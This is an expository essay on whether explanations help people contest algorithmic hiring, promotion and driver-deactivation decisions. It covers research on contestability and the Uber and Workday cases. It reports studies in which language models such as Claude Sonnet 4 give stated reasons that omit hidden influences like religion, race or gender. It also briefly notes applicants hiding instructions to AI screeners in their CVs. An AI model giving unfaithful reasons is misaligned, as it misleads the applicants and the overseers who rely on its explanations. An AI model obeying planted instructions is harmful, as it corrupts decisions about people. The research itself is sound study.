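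A larger test followed at a machine-learning conference in 2026. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, did not decide in advance which biases to look for. They had a language model suggest attributes that might matter, then generated two versions of each CV that differed in one attribute. Seven models decided whether to interview each candidate for a software engineering job, using up to 1,336 pairings of a CV with the job description. The researchers counted an attribute as a hidden influence if it met two conditions:

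- It changed the interview rate by more than chance could plausibly explain.
- The model's reasoning cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

Five of the seven models favoured women in this way, and five favoured candidates with Black-sounding names. One also favoured Spanish speakers, although the job description did not mention languages. The differences were mostly between three and five percentage points. A four-point difference means that about four more candidates in every hundred would get an interview with the favoured version of their CV. A rejected candidate could not tell from the model's reasons whether that version would have got her an interview.

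In a test of loan decisions, the same researchers added one sentence about religion to an application and left the finances unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version, citing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, saying the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. It didn't mention religion in either case. The rejected applicant could check the ratio, find that it was correct, and reasonably conclude that the refusal was fair. An explanation like this doesn't reveal an unfair decision, even though every fact in it is true.

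Models differed in how much they disclosed. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one attribute related to race in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, while GPT-4.1 mentioned it in 6%. Disclosing more did not make Grok unbiased. It sometimes cited a candidate's likely background in their favour and sometimes dismissed the same kind of information as irrelevant.

These results are stronger evidence that stated reasons omit influences than of who benefits from those influences. All the hidden gender effects in hiring favoured women, but Arcuschin and colleagues warn that flaws in the generated CVs could have affected which gender was favoured, and they tested only one job. The seven models date from 2025, and developers have since released newer ones. When the researchers secretly instructed a model to be biased, their method detected 85% of the biases that the model concealed and never mistook an openly stated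 bias for a hidden one.

Checking an explanation against the CV can catch an invented gap in someone's experience, but a reason can match the CV perfectly without having influenced the decision. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring systems based on language models, examines whether a system's assessments and reasons remain consistent with the CV, including when a candidate hides instructions to the AI in their application. The audit does not claim to establish what happened inside the model.

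The quality of the reasons can also vary with the candidate. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a system rejects two equally qualified applicants. The one with a stereotypically white male name is told that he needs leadership experience in teams from several departments and should apply again once he has it. The one with a stereotypically Black female name is told only that she does not appear to meet the requirements. An audit of the decisions would find nothing wrong, but only the man received a reason he could check or dispute.

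### Simple models and audits

Defenders of explanations can reply that most of these problems come from explaining models nobody can read, and that the interpretable models Rudin recommends would avoid them. An employee who has the promotion formula can see that it counts absences, whichever counterfactual the company emphasises.

The reply is right about faithfulness, but it does much less to ensure that people draw the right conclusion. Goyal's and Schoeffer's participants already had explanations of logistic regressions, and they still missed the proxy or failed to pick out the wrong recommendations. A readable formula is also of little use if the company publishes only a summary. The three analysts, for example, disagreed about a formula with four inputs. A short formula also cannot assess a cover letter or a video interview.

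Audits avoid a different part of the problem because they test what a system does, not the reasons it gives. An auditor who changes only the name on a thousand CVs can detect a bias that appears in none of the explanations. Arcuschin and colleagues designed their method to detect such biases, and it works without access to the model's internals. It can still miss influences that nobody thinks to test, and it does not determine whether an influence is unlawful or even inappropriate. They describe its findings as candidates for further investigation.

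Once an audit has found a bias, the developer can try to remove it instead of relying on applicants to notice it. Karvonen and Marks found directions in a model's internal calculations that correlated with race and gender, and edited them while the model was running. This usually reduced the differences in interview rates to below 1%, and always to below 2.5%, while the models largely kept their performance. When discrimination affects thousands of decisions, such a repair protects applicants better than letters explaining the decisions.

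Audit results could also make explanations more useful, depending on what else people are told. The bias audits that New York City requires contain figures much like the one that Goyal and colleagues disclosed to their participants. That figure had no clear effect on its own, but participants recognised the hidden bias more often when they also learned which universities stood in for gender, or when they also had an explanation. An employer that wanted staff to be able to spot an unfair promotion score would therefore have to publish the audit, explain the individual score, and say which of its inputs are linked to a protected characteristic.

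## What information can overturn a decision

An employee who wants a refused promotion reversed needs different information from one who wants to do better next year. Huang and Grote separate three purposes that explanations can serve:

- Justification is about whether an organisation should use a model at all. It depends on the model's overall track record and on the choices behind it, rather than on any one person's score.
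- Recourse aims at a better decision in future.
- Contesting concerns a past decision. It requires information that a person can use "as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked". Huang and Grote use "revoked" loosely, to include review, correction and a rerun of the procedure.

The burden of proof also differs. Developers and employers have to show that a model is reliable, and experts do most of that work. An employee who contests a decision has to find the error herself, usually without training. Recourse assumes that the two sides cooperate and that the advice reflects how the model works. In a contest their interests conflict, because the employer could lose trust or money if she finds an error. An employer might prove that its score is right about 95% of employees, which helps to justify using it but doesn't refute an employee who says she is among the other 5%.

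Huang and Grote distinguish two standards of evidence. Information meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious possibility of error, enough to warrant a review. It meets the overturn standard if it is enough to reverse the decision. They ask only whether explanations meet the triggering standard, which is a lenient test because a review can still confirm the decision.

### Why advice rarely works as evidence

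A counterfactual explanation tells a rejected applicant what would have led to a different decision. To be useful as advice, it has to identify something she can change, such as doing another internship, but the grounds for a complaint are often things she can't change, such as her race, gender or age. "You would have got an interview if you were three years younger" is useless as advice, but it could be strong evidence of discrimination. Huang and Grote conclude that a single counterfactual can't be expected to serve both purposes. Software designed to find the smallest or easiest change will usually miss the counterfactual that someone needs to contest a decision.

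Huang and Grote imagine an applicant, Kenji, whom a model would have accepted with one more year of experience. It would also have accepted him if he were white, though the software treats that as a larger change. They argue that Kenji should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race, even if race was not the main reason for the decision, because it should not have affected the decision at all. They disagree with Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, who favour the explanation that best conveys why the decision was made. Such an explanation could be accurate and still leave out race because experience counted for more.

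Ruling out discrimination takes many counterfactuals. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. Testing race and gender separately would miss this. With $n$ inadmissible features and one alternative value for each, there are $2^n - 1$ combinations to test. That makes 3 for two features, 31 for five and 1,023 for ten, and features such as age add more because they have several alternative values. A computer can produce each counterfactual quickly, but a rejection letter listing a thousand of them would be too long for applicants to read.

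An employer could run such tests itself and report only the results. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes a system that checks each decision and can send a suspect rejection to a human before it becomes final. The candidate could then learn that she would have advanced if proxies for protected characteristics had not lowered her score by a stated number of points. This would give her much better grounds for contesting the rejection than advice about internships would. However, she would depend on the employer to run the audit, choose sensible proxies and pass on the result.

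### Errors that have nothing to do with discrimination

A model that is reliable in general can still be wrong about an unusual person. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. The pattern is reasonable, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. If he learned that the prediction depended on his diet, he could argue that the pattern doesn't apply to him. To do so, he would need to know a good deal about iron and anaemia, and the software would have to select the counterfactual about his diet from all those available.

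Contesting a decision may require less expertise in hiring. If a model treats short jobs as a sign of unreliability, an applicant whose last three employers went bankrupt can object without any expertise, but only if she finds out that the short jobs counted against her.

Errors in the data are simpler. Aisha, a mortgage applicant in the same paper, is refused because the bank has her debt-to-income ratio wrong. If her true ratio was already low enough, a counterfactual would reveal the mistake only if it stated the ratio she needed. The bank could instead show Aisha her record and ask her to confirm it, so that finding the error didn't depend on which counterfactual she received. Employers could do the same before they score anyone, without any explanation software.

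### Letting people question the model

Nobody can choose the right counterfactual for everyone in advance, so Huang and Grote would let people test their own counterfactuals on the model. The number of tests has to be limited because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information from it. Techniques that protect privacy also work only if there is a limit.

A person then has to decide how to use her questions. She could start with her strongest suspicion, or spread the questions across different parts of her record. She may also not know which facts matter, much as a patient with a headache may not think to mention the change in routine that caused it. This is the main reason Huang and Grote want case workers to help. They also suggest expanding model cards, short documents about a model's performance, to list the features that matter most on average.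 They accept that this would cost money and that privileged people would be better able to exploit what they learned about the model.

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) sets out a similar right in more detail. After an adverse decision, a person would have 30 days to request access to the version of the model that made it, and could then test up to 50 altered versions of their record. Standard checks for protected characteristics would use 10 to 15 of those tests. Fifty tests would be enough to try every combination of changes to five two-valued features, but six features would require 63.

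In Stewart's example, a hiring system gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71. Maria can then appeal, and the employer has to justify the difference, but she doesn't automatically get the job. The result meets Huang and Grote's triggering standard, and an adjudicator decides whether to reverse the decision. An employer could cheat by making the model behave better during tests. Stewart proposes unannounced checks by regulators and penalties for treating test queries differently from real applications.

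### Three ways to define the right decision

Freiesleben and colleagues look for evidence that would meet the higher standard. They begin with what the decision-maker wants to know but cannot observe. Suppose the company in the promotion case wants to promote people who would do well in the higher job. Let $y$ be 1 if the employee would do well and 0 otherwise. Let $x$ be her true record and $\tilde{x}$ the record in the company's system. A decision of 1 means promotion.

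- The normatively correct decision is $d^* = y$. The company promotes her exactly when she would do well.
- The epistemically correct decision is $d(x) = 1$ if $p(x) > \tau$, and 0 otherwise. Here $p(x)$ is the true probability that someone with her record would do well, and $\tau$ is the threshold the company has chosen.
- The actual decision is $\hat{d}(\tilde{x}) = 1$ if $\hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau$, and 0 otherwise. Here $\hat{p}$ is the model's estimate, which it makes from the recorded data.

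"Normative" refers to the employer's own aim, whether or not it is morally defensible. "Epistemic" refers to what the evidence supports. In the promotion case, the score corresponds to the estimate and 70 to the threshold, except that a score of exactly 70 is enough.

An employer can draw the right conclusion from its evidence and still reject someone it should have accepted. Suppose 30% of people with a certain record would do well, and the company requires at least an even chance. Its evidence justifies refusing all of them, but three in ten of those refusals will be mistakes. Any employer that sets a threshold accepts some errors of this kind.

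From these definitions Freiesleben and colleagues derive four levels of contestability, listed here from strongest to weakest.

| Level | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The company refused someone who would have done well |
| Epistemic contestability | Her true record, judged by the company's own threshold, called for promotion |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about someone with a similar record |
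| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for someone with a similar record, even if the decision is right |

An employee who establishes either of the top two has a reason to demand a reversal. The bottom two give her little support for one, because almost every model makes mistakes about some people.

### Why common explanations show only an error nearby

People often judge explanations by rules of thumb. They expect similar people to get the same decision, a change for the better to help rather than hurt, and certain facts to settle a case on their own. Freiesleben and colleagues pair these expectations with counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors, respectively. They prove that even when a rule of thumb is correct, a conflict between it and the explanation establishes only one of the bottom two levels.

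For example, a decision tree trained on 800 German credit records rejected an applicant who had asked for a loan of 1,344, but would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME also indicated that asking for more money improved the applicant's chances. The model is clearly flawed, but this does not show that the applicant should get the loan, because perhaps the model should have rejected both requests.

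In an artificial example, each person has a single feature $x$ between 0 and 1, which is also their true probability of success, and the threshold for acceptance is 0.5. The model wrongly estimates the probability as $2x$ below 0.5 and as $2 - 2x$ from 0.5 upwards, so it accepts people between about 0.25 and 0.75.

The model refuses someone at 0.20, and a counterfactual shows that it would have accepted her at 0.26. Two people this similar should get the same decision, so the model must be wrong about one of them. In this case, it should have refused both. LIME can mislead in the same way. At 0.60, it would show that a higher $x$ lowers the estimate, which is the wrong direction, yet the model is right to accept this person.

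The argument about Anchors is less general than it looks, because in its example the rule of thumb does not cover the person who receives the explanation. The rule is that anyone below 0.5 should be refused, while the model accepts everyone from just above 0.25 to 0.75, and she is at 0.55. If a correct rule did cover her, a decision that contradicted it would be epistemically wrong by definition. Suppose that under a valid company rule, everyone with five years in the role and a top rating qualifies, and the company refuses an employee who has both. She can prove her case with the rule and the refusal letter, so the anchor adds almost nothing.

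### Evidence that could justify a reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence for contesting a decision. The simplest is an incorrect feature value, meaning a wrong fact in the record. If an employee who was denied promotion proves the true value, and the model would have promoted her with it, the decision is epistemically contestable. The proof assumes that the model is correct, which an employer that relies on it can hardly deny. To use this evidence, she needs to see her data and rerun the model with the correction.

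Overruling evidence is a relevant fact that the model never considers. A student accused of cheating by software might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. Even if the accusation was reasonable given what the software measured, it could become unreasonable once somebody looked at the drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the principle of total evidence, that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have. They prove that an ideal model with extra information makes no more wrong decisions on average than an ideal model without it. The proof assumes that the decision-maker has the extra information about everyone, but employees choose what to submit and will mostly submit what helps them. An employer therefore has to assess the new evidence rather than simply add it to the score.

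The third kind is predictive multiplicity, which exists when equally well-supported models give the same person different outcomes. Developers make many choices that the data don't settle, including arbitrary ones such as the random numbers used to start training. These choices can change the outcomes for individuals while barely changing a model's overall accuracy.

Suppose the company trains 100 such models, and 60 would refuse the employee while 40 would promote her. If she deserves promotion by the company's standard, 60 of the models are wrong about her. If she doesn't, 40 are wrong. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her. In general, the chance is at least as large as the smaller of the two shares, provided her data are correct:

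$$P(\hat{d} \neq d) \ge \min\{P(\hat{d} = 1),\, P(\hat{d} = 0)\}$$

This figure describes the practice of picking one model from many, not a 40% chance that her refusal is wrong. If refusal is the right decision, the model that refused her was right, even if many others would have been wrong. But 40 models reached a different decision, so the company's evidence doesn't settle her case. That is a good reason to review the decision, but a weaker reason to reverse it than a wrong fact in her record would be.

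### How much weight disagreement between models deserves

*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) argues that developers can add a measurement of multiplicity to any modelling process, and that auditors may be able to measure it too. The difficult part is finding the set of models that perform about equally well.

The problem may also affect fewer people than the theory allows. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that models predicting reoffending agreed far more often than the theoretical minimum. It argues that where they disagree, the institution should give the person the benefit of the doubt, at least when the consequence is punitive. An employer could apply this rule to dismissals by keeping anyone whom a substantial share of the models recommend keeping. The rule is harder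 to apply to promotions, because when there is only one post, giving one employee the benefit of the doubt denies the post to a colleague whom other models may recommend.

Ganesh, Taik and Farnadi (2025) note in *Systemizing Multiplicity* that some arbitrariness in hiring may be acceptable or necessary to prevent homogenisation, in which every employer turns down the same people. If employers' models disagree, an applicant rejected by one can still succeed with another. This defence of arbitrariness is weaker when an employee seeks promotion, because she usually has only one employer.

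When a manager makes the final decision, disagreement between models might also have no effect on the outcome. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), which reports a field experiment in college admissions, says that earlier research rarely tested whether such disagreement affects human decisions.

### Whether the GDPR gives access to this evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that people in the EU may already have rights to all three kinds of evidence, at least when a decision is fully automated. The right to express a point of view would let the employee submit overruling evidence. They read the right to an explanation broadly enough to include her recorded data, some what-if queries and a figure for predictive multiplicity. They also cite the preamble, under which organisations should correct inaccurate data and minimise errors.

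The argument is strongest for a person's data, which she can obtain and correct regardless of who made the decision, and for her right to be heard. It is weaker for what-if queries. *Dun & Bradstreet* suggests that a company may have to say how different data would have changed the result, but not that people may choose which changes to ask about. The argument is weakest for multiplicity, because the Court required an explanation of the procedure actually applied, and the other models were never applied to anyone.

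Employers would object to having to train extra models, reveal commercial information and answer every submission. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that it may be questionable for a decision-maker to automate decisions if it can't support the people who contest them. That is a reasonable demand for dismissals. For an employer with thousands of applicants per vacancy, it would probably make sense to offer everyone the information that takes less work to provide, and offer the rest to those who can point to a possible error.

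### What the argument assumes

Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the employer wants to get the decision right by its own standards and will change it if shown an error. Huang and Grote assume something closer to the opposite. Both situations occur, but an employee can't tell in advance which she is in. Freiesleben and colleagues leave open who should provide the evidence and who should mediate when the employer resists.

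Freiesleben and colleagues also leave out ethical objections to the employer's standards. They accept that people can contest decisions on ethical grounds, but say other researchers already study this. If a company defines success as a good rating from a supervisor, and supervisors underrate part-time staff, refusing a capable part-timer can be correct at every level in the table. She would then have no grounds to contest the decision under this framework, though she may have a strong complaint.

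Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argued that counterfactual explanations would help people contest decisions by revealing which facts mattered. That claim is defensible when the data contain errors. An employer may hold thousands of facts about an employee, and a counterfactual can show her which one to check first. If it also includes the recorded value, it can expose the error. The proofs about nearby errors don't rule this out, because they compare explanations with general rules of thumb, not with what a person knows about herself. But Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, point out that Wachter et al.'s only example of contesting a decision involves inaccurate or missing data. The defence doesn't help someone when the model draws the wrong conclusion from correct data.

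Freiesleben and colleagues cite Selbst and Barocas for the idea that explanations help people contest decisions when combined with intuition. Selbst and Barocas could answer that they were mostly warning against relying on intuition. They agree that it can catch an obvious mistake. One hospital model learned that asthma lowered the risk of dying from pneumonia, because patients with asthma had received faster and more intensive care. Doctors could see at once that the pattern was misleading. But often a pattern is merely strange. Selbst and Barocas mention a finding that employees who installed a web browser other than their computer's default stayed longer in their jobs. An applicant rejected for using the default browser can't tell by intuition whether this link is meaningful or a coincidence.

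Selbst and Barocas would therefore ask employers for something close to a process-centric explanation, a record of the aims, constraints and choices behind a model. Such a record could help the part-timer challenge the model's aim if it showed that the company chose supervisors' ratings only because they were easy to collect. She would still need evidence about her own case to show that a better aim would have got her promoted.

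### Four possible errors behind a score of 64

The employee in the promotion case scored 64 and needed 70. The table lists four things that could have gone wrong, each considered on its own.

| What went wrong | What would reveal it | What she would still need for a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| The system never recorded two projects she led, so her true score is 70 | A copy of her record, or an explanation that states the number of projects counted | Proof that she led them |
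| Her six days of absence were protected leave | A counterfactual about absences, or an account of how the company counts leave | A law or policy against counting it |
| An equally accurate model gives her 71 | A comparison of models, but no explanation of the one the company used | Similar results from many models, and a rule for resolving the disagreement |
| She did the higher job for a year, but the model has no field for this | A complete list of what the model counts | Evidence of how well she did it |

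Whether she notices the missing projects depends on how the explanation is worded. If she is told "You needed two more projects", she might take it as advice and spend a year following it. "You needed six projects, and you had four" would show her that the company has the number wrong. An anchor about people with "no more than four projects" would also alert her, because she knows that she has completed six. The attribution would not, because it doesn't state how many projects the system counted. Once she proves the two projects, anyone can put six into the company's formula and get 70, so the company would have to reject its own formula to defend the refusal.

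The attribution can mislead her about the protected leave. If she adds back the four points that absences cost her relative to the average employee, she gets only 68 and may conclude that her leave made no difference. She should instead be compared with someone who has no countable absences, which gives 70. The counterfactual "we would have promoted you with no absences" makes this clear, although it is poor advice for someone who was ill. Software looking for changeable features could select this counterfactual, so it is an exception to the pattern that Huang and Grote describe. The definitions that Freiesleben and colleagues use don't settle this case. If absence does predict worse performance, the refusal may be epistemically correct, and she has to object that the company isn't allowed to use the information. If the company's own policy excludes protected leave, the recorded value of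 six is wrong.

The alternative model is 20 + 9 × rating + 2 × years + 3 × projects − 0.5 × absences. It gives her 20 + 36 + 6 + 12 − 3 = 71, because it adds four more points for her rating than the company's formula does and takes off three fewer for her absences. A complete and faithful explanation of the company's formula could give her no hint of this, and trying different inputs in that formula wouldn't help either. One rival formula isn't enough, because someone who searches for long enough can probably find one that promotes almost anybody near the cutoff. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want a random sample of models, drawn without looking at the person's record. The company has good reason to let a person decide if 45 out of 100 models would promote her, but very little if only one would.

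Most explanations would leave out her year in the higher job, because counterfactuals and attributions cover only what the model measures. She can't enter it as a what-if question either. A global explanation, the least personal kind, would show the omission if it listed every input. Her performance that year is probably better evidence of whether she would do well than anything in the formula, so it comes closest to showing that the refusal was normatively wrong. The company might reply that her supervisor's rating already reflects that year, which she could check by asking what period the rating covers. The company would also be entitled to see all her appraisals from the higher job, including any that support the refusal.

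## What happens when workers contest a decision

If the system missed two of the employee's projects, her correct score is 70 and the company should have promoted her. She can fail at any of the six steps needed to get the promotion: learning that the company used a score, obtaining the reasons and her data, finding the error, filing a challenge in time, getting a proper review, and securing a worthwhile remedy.

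Suppose 100 employees have wrong scores, and half of those who reach each of the six steps drop out there. Only one or two would get a remedy ($100 \times 0.5^6 \approx 1.6$). If explanations were so good that nobody dropped out while obtaining reasons or looking for the error, the number would rise to about six. These rates are invented, and in practice the steps affect one another, since someone with a clear explanation may be more willing to file. But explanations act directly on only two of the six steps, so an employer could greatly improve its explanations and still reverse few wrong decisions.

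### Finding out and filing

Some people never contest a decision because they don't know they can. In a survey the Dutch data protection authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five residents of the Netherlands didn't know they could ask for a person to step in after a computer made a decision about them (PPC Land, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*).

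People who do ask for their data may not get it in time. A company can extend the GDPR's usual one-month deadline by two months if the request is complex. A German employee normally has only three weeks from written notice of her dismissal to challenge it in court, so she may have to sue before she knows whether her score was wrong. Americans have longer to file a federal discrimination charge, 180 days or 300 in states with their own agency, but the extra time doesn't help much if an applicant has no right to see her data.

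Rejected applicants also have trouble getting reasons. In *Meister* (C-415/10, 2012), an employer had twice rejected a woman without interviewing her, although she met its advertised requirements. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that discrimination law did not entitle her to know whether the employer had hired someone else, or on what criteria. But a court can count an employer's refusal to disclose anything as part of the evidence of discrimination.

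Many people who know about a decision and dislike it still do not appeal. Sarah Myers West surveyed 519 social media users about the removal of their content, and found that 230 had appealed and 245 had chosen not to. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) reports that some of those who chose not to appeal did not know how or did not expect a response. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) reports that some who did appeal never heard back. Losing a job is far more serious than losing a post, so dismissed workers probably try harder to contest the decision. But an employee who contests a promotion decision usually keeps working for the supervisor whose rating she may have to question, and she may fear retaliation even where the law forbids it.

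Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins* describes interviews with 44 people in the United States and India about refusals of housing assistance. The refusals did not involve algorithms. The interviewees included applicants, officials, and intermediaries such as lawyers and social workers. Applicants needed an explanation to contest a refusal, but an explanation alone was not enough, because many were afraid to object or lacked access to legal knowledge.

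### Review and remedy

A reviewer who opens the employee's record and sees four projects will confirm the score of 64. To find the mistake, the reviewer has to look outside the system, for instance by asking who led the two missing projects. That takes time, and someone who approved the original score has little reason to do it. Human reviewers can also be hard to persuade. In the housing interviews, some applicants could not present their case convincingly to officials, and in India officials sometimes ignored them.

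A successful challenge may still come too late. In the invented case, everyone who scores 70 gets promoted, so correcting the record should settle the matter, but most employers have a limited number of posts. If a colleague with 76 had taken the only post, the employee could prove the error and still have no claim to the job. If the colleague had scored 68, the company would have to choose between demoting someone who had done nothing wrong and offering the employee something else, such as back pay or the next vacancy.

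Employers can avoid some of these problems by asking people for information before they decide. Some of the American housing applicants had a right to explain their circumstances before an official could refuse them because of a criminal record. The researchers suggest that an algorithm could prompt people for more information when a case is close to the cutoff. An employer that asked everyone who scored within ten points of 70 to check their records would probably have found the two missing projects while the post was still open.

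Restoring a ride-hailing driver's account is easier than reversing a promotion decision, because the platform can readmit one driver without removing another. Drivers who contest a deactivation should therefore have a better chance of getting it reversed than most employees who contest a decision.

### The Uber and Ola drivers

Drivers for Uber and its competitor Ola brought their cases in Amsterdam because both companies controlled drivers' data from the Netherlands. They had support from the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), a British union, and Worker Info Exchange, which helps workers obtain their data. Some drivers wanted to know how the companies managed them. They asked Uber how it matched drivers with passengers, and about its upfront prices and average ratings. They asked Ola about its fraud probability scores, "earning profiles" and allocation of trips. Other drivers wanted to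 know why Uber had closed their accounts for alleged fraud.

The Amsterdam District Court decided three of these cases in March 2021. In one, four drivers contested Uber's closure of their accounts (WageIndicator, *March 2021*). Uber's software had flagged possible fraud, but two risk-team employees had to agree before Uber deactivated anyone, so the court held that the decisions were not fully automated. It still ordered Uber to reveal the data behind two of the deactivations (TaxiPoint, *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory*). Drivers did better against Ola, which had to explain the logic of a fully automated decision. No Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation before (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021).

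A separate judgment from the same period went much further. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports that the court ordered Uber to restore the drivers' accounts within a week and pay €3,536.89 in costs. The blog dates the order to 14 April 2021, while lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2022) date it to 24 February. It covered five British drivers and one Dutch driver, according to TaxiPoint's *UK & Dutch courts order Uber to reinstate drivers*, and ADCU called it the first time a court had overturned an automated dismissal. But it was a default judgment, made without hearing Uber's side, and Uber said it would contest the ruling. The order is therefore weak evidence of how courts decide such disputes after hearing both sides. One of the drivers also needed a ruling from a London court to get back the licence he needed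 for his work.

The drivers appealed the March rulings, and on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely granted their requests for information (Metikoš, 2023). The drivers accused of fraud had received a notice that their accounts were closed, but WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that nobody at Uber had spoken to them or heard their side. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber had told them the deactivation was final.

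Uber argued that its risk team in Kraków had investigated every case by hand. The appeal court found that Uber had not shown this review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted by Fountain Court, the chambers of a barrister who assisted the drivers), and reversed the District Court's finding on human involvement. The appeal court ordered Uber to give the drivers the personal data behind its decisions, in a form that let them check whether the data were accurate and lawfully used. Uber also had to disclose the factors it had considered and their weights at an aggregate level. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) adds that Uber could not use trade secrecy to withhold information relevant to explaining the decisions.

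The data could help a driver prove that a trip record was wrong. The weights would help less, because a driver who learns that detours count heavily towards suspicion of fraud still doesn't know which detour Uber objected to, or whether a closed road caused it.

Two of the drivers, from Britain and Portugal, went back to court because Uber had not complied. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* gives the union's account of the 5 October 2023 ruling. Uber had supplied more information about the human review that the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic, but nothing meaningful about the profiling, the factors or the logic. It again cited security and trade secrets, and tried to reopen the question of whether the decisions were automated. The District Court ruled that Uber owed €584,000 in penalties, or €4,000 a day for 146 days, and that the amount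 would keep growing until Uber complied. The judge thought Uber might be deliberately withholding information to protect its business model.

The 2023 rulings gave drivers a right to information and penalised Uber for withholding it. They did not decide whether the drivers had committed fraud or order Uber to reopen any accounts. After two levels of court and an enforcement case, two of the drivers still lacked the explanation that was supposed to help them begin contesting the decisions. Few people could have pursued the case this far without the backing of a union or another organisation.

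### The 2026 fine and the missing figures on appeals

A complaint to regulators led to a much larger penalty. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to the French data protection authority, CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The Dutch authority took over the investigation because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026. The authority found that Uber had, with no human involvement, suspended drivers for suspected fraud and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. It also found that Uber had not properly informed drivers about these decisions.

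The findings concern 2018 to 2022, and the authority says Uber has since stopped the practice. Uber has appealed. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber says that suspensions were usually brief, that drivers could dispute them, and that it never automated permanent deactivations. A fine does not compensate drivers or restore their accounts, so the Swiss digital-rights group PersonalData.io is preparing a class action to seek compensation, more than five years after the original complaint.

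Uber called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure doesn't show how many drivers appealed or got their accounts back. More importantly, according to the 2023 appeal judgment, the court had no examples or numbers of cases in which the risk team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent.

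Platforms should publish how many deactivations drivers contest and how many the platforms then reverse, but these numbers alone wouldn't show whether the original decisions were sound. If a platform reverses half of all contested deactivations, it may be making many mistakes, or only drivers with strong cases may be appealing. If it reverses 2%, the original decisions may be good, or the reviewers may be deferring to the software. An independent check of a random sample of deactivations, including ones nobody contested, would help distinguish these possibilities.

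### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley contested job rejections without having received an explanation for any of them. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used software from the HR company Workday, and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. In 2023 he sued Workday in a federal court in California, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

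Mobley's main theory is disparate impact, that an apparently neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. The evidence is results across many applicants, so he doesn't have to show why the software ranked him low for a particular job. He does need data that Workday and its customers hold, and a lawsuit lets him demand it.

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers, because the complaint described software that performed part of their hiring work. In May 2025, she provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action for people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday's platform since September 2020. Workday had told the court that its customers used the software to reject 1.1 billion applications in that period, but Lin did not consider the group's possible size a reason to leave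 people uninformed about the case. Workday denies discriminating and says that its customers make the hiring decisions. Lin did not decide in either ruling whether Workday's tools discriminate. A court can later break up a provisional collective if the applicants' situations differ too much.

A pattern of decisions can prove that a group was wronged without identifying which members were harmed. Suppose 1,000 older and 1,000 younger applicants are equally qualified, and software advances 100 older applicants and 200 younger ones. At the younger group's rate, another 100 older applicants would have advanced. But the software rejected 900 older applicants, so the chance that any given one would otherwise have advanced is only about one in nine. The figures are a strong reason to change the software, but they do not entitle any particular applicant to a job.

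The two approaches therefore catch different errors. The drivers' data requests could reveal that Uber had recorded a trip incorrectly, which Mobley's comparison of age groups would miss, but that comparison could reveal a bias that appears in no individual explanation. Applicants have to opt in to Mobley's collective action, so they must first learn that it exists and that they applied through Workday. If they win, they could receive money, and Workday might have to change its tools, but most of the jobs they applied for will have gone to other people years earlier.

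### What people want from a review

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to short-term visitors. Seven knew little about AI, seven a moderate amount and seven a lot. Each read a letter, made to look as if it came from their city, warning that they had let their home illegally and might have to pay a penalty of up to €21,750 in future. The letter mentioned that the city used AI to detect illegal rentals. The researchers based the case on a system that Amsterdam had proposed but not put into use.

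The participants then saw information about the system, including a feature attribution that gave the street code +3.87 and an anonymous report +2.5. All 21 mainly wanted to know why the system had flagged them, which they could not learn from the attribution. One complained that a probability could rest on "a thousand things" and asked for the reasoning instead of the numbers. Many also wanted to see the policy behind the decision so they could check whether they had broken it. If the city tells a person that it has no record of her licence, she can send a copy. Knowing that her street raised her risk score gives her no similar way to prove her case.

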